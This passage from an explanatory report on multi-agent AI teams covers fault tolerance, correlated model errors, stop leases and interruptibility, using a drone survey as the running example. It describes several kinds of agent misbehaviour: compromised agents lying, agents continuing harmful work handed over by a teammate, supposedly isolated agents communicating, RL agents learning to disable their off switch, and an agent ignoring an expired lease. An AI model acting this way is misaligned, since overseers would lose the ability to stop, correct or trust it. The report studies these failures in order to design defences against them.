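| AIME 2025 maths competition, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025 maths competition, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

CP-WBFT lost less accuracy on the five larger benchmarks, probably because a random answer to a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. The drop to 14.3% therefore overstates the damage a lying agent usually does, though CP-WBFT lost some accuracy on every task.

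In the HMMT test, the four honest agents answered every problem correctly before they communicated, but their accuracy fell to 93% after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus. The method tolerated three liars out of seven agents because each honest agent could solve the problems alone and didn't need to outvote anyone. On another set of 500 maths problems, communication raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%.

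All the compromised agents in these tests sent answers to unrelated questions. An agent that works through the problem itself should usually notice this, so the results don't show how well the method works against plausible false answers. The method also needs 91 language-model calls for seven agents to answer one question over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers alone.

### What the graph condition guarantees

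Self-Anchored Consensus requires an (F + 1)-robust network. In such a network, every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so it still has at least one after dropping F of them. Lee and colleagues also proved that, after this filtering, at least one agent's answers can still reach all the others, directly or through teammates.

Neither result guarantees that the remaining answers are right or that they come from honest agents. Suppose F is 3 and agent 5 has four neighbours, three of them liars. It scores its own answer 0.7, the honest neighbour's 0.2 and the liars' 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. It drops the three lowest, including the honest neighbour's, and keeps a liar's answer. The proof still holds, because it shows only that every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable one. Agent 5 assigns the scores itself, and the proof doesn't ensure that it judges the answers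 well.

W-MSR has a stronger guarantee, because it keeps honest agents within the range of honest values however badly they understand the flood. Answers such as "cell 12" and "cell 15" have no such range, so Lee and colleagues have to rely on the model to recognise a good answer. They warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong.

During a partition, the method may stall much as W-MSR does. With F set to 2, each of the three agents behind the ridge may drop both neighbours' answers and keep its own, which is still safer than copying a false answer that a compromised agent gives confidently.

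### Seven agents that make the same mistake

The classical theorems assume only that no more than F members are faulty. They don't require faults to be independent, but designers often rely on independence to justify their choice of F. Suppose each of seven agents misreads one photograph in ten. If their errors are independent, three or more agents misread the same photograph about 2.6% of the time. If all seven run the same model and always make the same mistakes, all seven are wrong 10% of the time, and a protocol designed to tolerate two faulty agents offers no protection.

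Using different models helps less than it might seem to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. Two closely related models did so 97% of the time. Some agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

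The same study found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. This is a problem for Self-Anchored Consensus. If agents 5 and 6 both mistake a reflection for dry ground, agent 5 will probably give agent 6's answer a high score.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really contains. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The number of effective votes among *k* judges is

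n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, seven judges are worth about 2.1, and no number of judges can be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and more complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

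Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But disagreement among people about each item explained at most about a third of the gap.

Shared errors are also common on questions that need specialised knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

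*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that if there is a share β of questions that every model gets wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β. The study found such shared failures in open-ended maths and programming, but almost none on multiple-choice questions. The same science questions produced shared failures when models had to write their own answers, but almost none when they could choose from a list. A defence that performs well on multiple-choice tests may therefore do worse when agents have to write a plan.

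### Messages that compromise their readers

A limit of two compromised agents has to hold for the whole mission, counting agents compromised along the way. A language-model agent reads messages as part of its prompt, so a message may change what it tries to do. This differs from a faulty depth sensor, which doesn't damage the sensors of the agents that receive its readings.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare the spread of unsafe behaviour to an epidemic, as *From Spark to Fire* did for errors. They argue that an agent may rarely start an unsafe course of action but often continue one it receives from a teammate, so a single deviation can make the whole group fail.

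To test part of this explanation, the researchers gave agents 20 tasks in four configurations. The agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they took over from an agent that had already started on a harmful course. The latter rate was 5–45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. Agents that refuse a harmful request may therefore still carry it out when it looks like unfinished work.

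This matters for teams with intermittent contact because they often hand work over. If agent 6 loses contact behind the ridge, agent 4 may continue the task from agent 6's last notes. But the researchers used a specially modified model to produce the unsafe work and tested only one handover at a time, so they didn't show that harm would spread from agent to agent on its own.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, observed ideas spreading over several steps through ordinary messages. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, but could keep notes in files. An idea that is passed on in a fraction *p* of meetings tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others (more than four, if *p* is 1/4). The ideas often changed as agents retold them, sometimes into a weaker version that spread just as well.

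Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and newer, more capable models mostly resisted them. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They also point out that more contagious ideas would have more chances to develop in larger groups of agents, and these could be harder to protect against.

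### Fewer links, fewer witnesses

If compromise can spread through messages, a designer might remove links to contain it, but W-MSR needs each of the seven agents to have at least four neighbours to withstand two liars that send everyone the same value. Reducing each agent's contacts from six to four keeps the team at that minimum. By the 1/p rule, an idea would then have to be passed on in about one in four meetings, rather than one in six, to begin spreading. This estimate is rough because the rule describes large networks where agents keep meeting new partners.

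The change could determine whether an idea dies out if it passes on in one meeting out of five. An idea that passes on in half of all meetings will still spread through a team with four links per agent. Even fewer links would slow it down, but leave honest agents with too few teammates to check a false report against.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that, in teams of six, far fewer agents adopted an idea when its source could reach only one teammate, who would have to pass it on to the rest. The result may overstate the benefit of removing links between agents, because the researchers had developed the ideas in teams where the source could reach everyone.

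The harm from extra links also depends on how agents treat what they receive. In the commonsense test by Lee and colleagues, accuracy under CP-WBFT, where agents copied whoever claimed to be most certain, fell to 37.1% in a sparser network and to 14.3% when all the agents were linked, so the extra links mainly spread the damage. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, where agents checked each answer, accuracy ended at 66.7% in the sparser network and 69.5% in the full one, which suggests that the extra links did little harm and may have helped slightly.

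The designer can also keep a link but restrict what it carries. A depth reading in a fixed numerical format can be false, but it leaves little room for instructions. The same link would be riskier if it carried free text or unfinished plans. Agents may also have links the designer doesn't know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating.

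### Counting agents that are easy to copy

A quorum of five out of seven is meaningful only if the team knows that it has seven members. A drone team can establish this by issuing keys before take-off. Language-model agents are much easier to copy than drones, and one person can start many copies and give each its own key. Signatures then show which keys approved a decision, but not how many different people or models the approvals came from.

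DecentLLMs gives every agent a key and assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. Jo and Park designed it with open networks in mind, but an honest majority is hard to ensure there if anyone can easily add agents. Radio fingerprints helped robot swarms detect fake members because every robot has to transmit from a physical location, but two programs in the same data centre provide no comparable evidence that they are separate agents.

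Even honest copies can make a vote count misleading. If the operator replaced one agent with five copies, the team would have more votes but hardly any new information, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. A rule that gave all copies of one model a single vote would reduce seven drones running that model to one voter, even though each drone sees a different part of the valley. It makes more sense to count separate observations when the team is estimating the water's depth, and separate models when it is interpreting a photograph.

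### When there is no right answer

Lee and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer. This holds for a calculation, which an agent can check by repeating it, and for a depth reading, which a drone can check by flying to the cell. But some choices, such as which of two radio channels to use, have no correct answer. The agents only need to agree, so scoring answers for correctness can't expose a member that is trying to change the group's choice.

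Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such choices form and change. They repeatedly paired random agents from a group of 24 or 48, and each agent in the pair picked a letter. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group, yet the whole group came to use the same letter.

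The researchers then took groups that had settled on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other. Everyone switched once there were enough of these committed agents, while smaller numbers left the group divided. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents.

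Testing agents individually wouldn't have revealed this. When agents had no memory of earlier meetings, they showed no significant preference between the two letters. A preference emerged only after a few meetings, because the agents responded differently to equivalent histories. For example, if an agent had failed to match twice, once with each letter, how strongly it favoured the letter M might depend on which letter it had tried first.

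The limit of two liars among seven follows from the number of agents and holds for any agents that follow the protocol, but the thresholds in the letter game depended on the model and the choice, so a designer couldn't calculate them from the size of the group. If the same range applied to a team of seven, one committed agent might reach the threshold with one model, while another model might require five.

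The experiments used older models, meaningless letters and random meetings, so the exact shares probably don't apply to a survey team. Agents that knew why they had chosen a radio channel might also be harder to persuade. The safest approach is to fix the choices that the operator can foresee in an ordinary program before take-off, so that a persistent teammate can't change them.

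## How can people stop agents they cannot reach?

The operator also has to decide before take-off how the drones will stop. A stop order to agents 5, 6 and 7 behind the ridge may arrive in a second, in an hour or never, and the two-generals result means no exchange of messages can guarantee that both sides stop together. But a drone that needs regular permission to continue can stop by itself when permission no longer arrives.

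### Permission that runs out

This kind of expiring permission is a lease, like those Amazon's programs hold on its servers. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server blocks changes to the file during those ten seconds unless the computer approves them. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

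For files that many computers share, Gray and Cheriton suggested an even simpler method. The server regularly broadcasts lease renewals to all the computers. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases on it to expire. The survey operator can likewise stop a drone by not renewing its lease, so no message has to cross the ridge.

### A 60-second lease

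Suppose the operator sends each drone a renewal every 20 seconds, and each renewal lets the drone work until 60 seconds after it was sent. A drone that loses contact can keep working for almost 60 seconds if it has just received a renewal, or for about 40 seconds if the next one was about to arrive.

The drone has to stop slightly earlier to allow for message delay and clock error. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis, the holder can rely on a lease for

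t_holder = t_lease − delay − ε

after receiving it, where ε is the most by which the two clocks may disagree. If a renewal takes 1 second to arrive and the clocks may differ by 2 seconds, agent 6 must stop 57 seconds after receiving it. At 2 metres per second, it could fly 114 metres in that time.

Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the drone's clock runs slow or the operator's runs fast, the operator may tell a helicopter that the airspace is clear while the drone is still working. The opposite errors only make the drone stop early.

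Lost renewals also cause needless stops. Agent 6 receives a renewal at second 1 and may work until second 58. If it misses the next two renewals, the third arrives at second 61, three seconds too late. A lease three times as long as the gap between renewals therefore survives one lost renewal but not two.

### How long should a lease last?

A longer lease causes fewer needless stops but leaves the operator waiting longer for a necessary one. With renewals every 20 seconds and a 10% chance of losing each one, independently of the others, the figures are:

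| Lease | Longest time a drone works after its last renewal | Lost renewals in a row that stop it | Needless stops per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 27 seconds | 1 | 16 an hour |
| 60 seconds | 57 seconds | 2 | 1.6 an hour |
| 120 seconds | 117 seconds | 5 | 1 in about 600 hours |

Losses near the ridge come in bursts, so the real figures would be worse. A drone that spent ten minutes behind the ridge would stop under any of these leases, but a ten-minute lease would leave the operator with no way to stop the drone during that time.

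The designer can avoid part of this conflict by giving different actions different leases. Agent 6's permission to fly at a safe height might last 15 minutes, while its permission to descend lasts only 60 seconds. When the shorter lease runs out, the agent climbs to the safe height and continues taking photographs. A safe time horizon, which limits how long a robot may repeat a movement, works like a lease whose length depends on how close the other robots are.

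A drone above the crest can pass renewals to the far side. Each renewal must keep its original sending time, because otherwise every relay would extend the lease.

Gray and Cheriton found that short leases were enough for files. With one computer per file, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent by 90%, and longer leases saved little more. But Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were too rare to affect average response times, which isn't true of radio links in the valley.

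### When an agent ignores its lease

A lease works only if its holder stops when it expires. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes, lost messages and partitions but not Byzantine agents, so a compromised agent 7 could keep flying.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop. On a drone, a small separate program could hold the lease and control the motors, so that the language model planning the flight couldn't extend its own permission. This protects against a model's mistakes, but not against an intruder who controls the whole drone.

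When an agent needs something from outside, whoever provides it can enforce the time limit. The charging pad could require a code that expires after ten minutes, and a database could require an access key that expires in the same way. Both check the time on their own clocks, so it makes no difference if the drone's clock is wrong or has been falsified.

A program designed to respect leases can still act on an expired one. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that obtains a lease to change a file, pauses for longer than the lease lasts, and then makes the change without detecting that the lease has expired. Checking the lease again just before writing isn't enough, for the same reason as in the Amazon outage. A slow network can also make a change arrive after the lease has expired. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, longer than many leases last.

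The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program obtains the lease. In Kleppmann's example, one program receives token 33 and pauses. Its lease expires, and a second program receives token 34 and writes to the store. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, the store rejects the write because it has already accepted one with token 34. The documentation for etcd, software that can issue such leases, recommends the same check.

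In this scheme, the store keeps accepting token 33 until it receives a higher number. To stop agent 6 from editing the shared map when no other agent is taking over, the operator must set the store to require token 34. The service that issues the tokens should sign them so that a compromised agent can't forge one.

Kleppmann thinks the service that issues the tokens would probably need a consensus protocol to make sure their numbers always rise. With such a protocol, a side without a quorum couldn't issue new tokens during a partition. Tokens also can't prevent collisions, because nothing in the air above the valley can check them.

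### What agents do when contact ends

The designer must also choose what an agent does when its lease runs out. European Union product rules require several classes of small drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost control link. If recovery fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that limits danger to people in the air and on the ground.

Road rules deal with a similar problem when a driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in lane while the driver does something else. If such a car signals the driver to take over and gets no response, it normally waits at least ten seconds, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

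| Agent | Common response to lost contact | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Returns to its take-off point | It may meet other drones on the way |
| Drone | Lands where it is | There may be people or deep water below |
| Driverless car | Pulls over or stops | It may block traffic or an ambulance |
| Software agent | Pauses | It may leave a change half finished |

Agents that lose contact together also respond at about the same time. Once the ridge cuts off agents 5, 6 and 7, their leases run out within about 20 seconds of one another. If all three return over the crest at the same height, they may collide, so the operator should assign each a different return height before take-off.

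### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, many driverless cars stopped in San Francisco when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, standing in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion.

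A backlog of requests can grow quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 15 arrive, 100 will be waiting after 20 minutes, and a new one will take 10 minutes to reach the front of the queue. One car waiting at a quiet junction does little harm, but many cars waiting across a city can block the streets.

Some of the stopped cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

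Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. These changes should shorten the queue, but probably by leaving more decisions to the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

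### Why resuming is harder than stopping

If each agent can stop safely on its own, a stop order can spread through a group without the agents having to agree first. Agent 4 stops and passes the order to agent 5, which stops and passes it to agent 6. The order may arrive late or several times without changing the result. It resembles the decisions that need no coordination, because new stop orders only add to the reasons to stop.

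Agents can safely resume only when no reason to stop remains, and an agent that is cut off can't confirm that on its own. Suppose the operator issues stop order 12 because of a helicopter, and agent 2 issues stop order 13 because it sees people on a roof. If agent 6 has received only order 12, it might resume when the operator lifts that order, even though order 13 still applies.

The team therefore needs one authority, either the operator or a quorum of agents, to track every stop order and decide when work can resume. Its permission to resume should list the stop orders it lifts, so that a late copy of one of them doesn't stop the team again. This difference between stopping and resuming is an inference from coordination theory and still needs testing on a divided team.

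Agents 4 and 5 are an exception because they can't safely stop one at a time while lifting their sensor cable. A stop order must also reach any agent doing part of the work for another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every task an agent has started or delegated, and having a safe procedure for resuming if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

An agent may also resume with outdated assumptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which a user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued as if nothing had changed.

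*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated drone that used its memory of recent traffic to avoid other aircraft. The drone became more likely to collide after a supervisor took control and handed it back. The researchers redesigned its memory to account for these interruptions. The best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

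### False stop orders

If any agent can stop the whole team indefinitely, one compromised agent can end the survey. Requiring three signatures on each stop order would prevent this if at most two agents are compromised, but then an agent couldn't stop the others if it were the only one to see a danger, such as a helicopter behind the ridge.

The team could instead let one agent trigger a short pause. The others would climb to a safe height for 60 seconds, then continue unless the operator or two more agents confirmed the warning. They wouldn't need to agree again to resume, because the order would include an end time. Limiting how many warnings each agent may send would prevent a compromised agent from pausing the team continually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends matching the intervention to the severity of the problem, from slowing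 an agent down to shutting it off.

The operator's signature prevents other people from forging an order, while a serial number and an expiry time keep an old order from taking effect again. Someone can still stop the drones by jamming the radio until their leases run out. Longer leases for low-risk work reduce the damage, but they also delay genuine stops. A needless stop may set a survey back only an afternoon, but it would matter more if the drones were delivering medicine.

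### Agents that learn from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. If frequent interruptions by people reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent roughly as one that still learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that interrupting agents safely is harder in a group, because agents also learn from interruptions to others. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because it can then travel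 faster. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake even when snow makes the road dangerous.

Interruptions provably don't distort what agents learn about each action if every agent can see what all the others did and uses a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action. If agents see only their own actions, however, interruptions can distort what they learn even with Q-learning.

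The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If agent B chooses 0 in 90% of rounds, agent A does best by choosing 0. If people force B to choose 1 in half of all rounds, B chooses 1 in 55% of rounds overall, and A learns to choose 1. If A ignores the interrupted rounds, 0 is again the better choice.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed telling every agent after each step whether any agent had been interrupted, so that they could all discard the interrupted steps. They proved that this restores the guarantee. The method also protects against a person who interrupts agents to teach them bad behaviour. But during a partition, agents 5, 6 and 7 wouldn't know about interruptions on the other side. They could store their observations and wait to learn from them until the team had reunited and combined its records.

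*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports that a single agent's response to interruption depended on its learning algorithm. In one test, an agent could disable its own off switch. Agents trained with two of the four algorithms left the switch alone, while those trained with the other two learned to disable it. But the two algorithms that produced agents that left the switch alone also produced agents that ignored damage to their control over their own movements. In another test, these agents went for a small reward that made their later moves partly random.

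The proofs in both papers cover programs that store their estimates in a table, so they don't establish how a large neural network would respond to interruptions.

### Halting jobs from one place

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks its research jobs and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

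凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Control Room checks permission whenever a job requests more output from a model. If staff or a monitoring program has stopped the job, the system rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, which in effect gives each job a short lease.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. One fault could therefore halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. That risk is probably acceptable because pausing an experiment rarely endangers anyone, though stopping a car at a junction might.

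This method suits agents that need the company's computers for every step. But it doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and programs it started elsewhere may keep running. In the valley, a drone that relied on a model on the operator's server would get no new instructions once it lost contact. If agent 6 carried its own model, shutting down the server wouldn't affect it, and the operator would have to wait for the agent's lease to run out.
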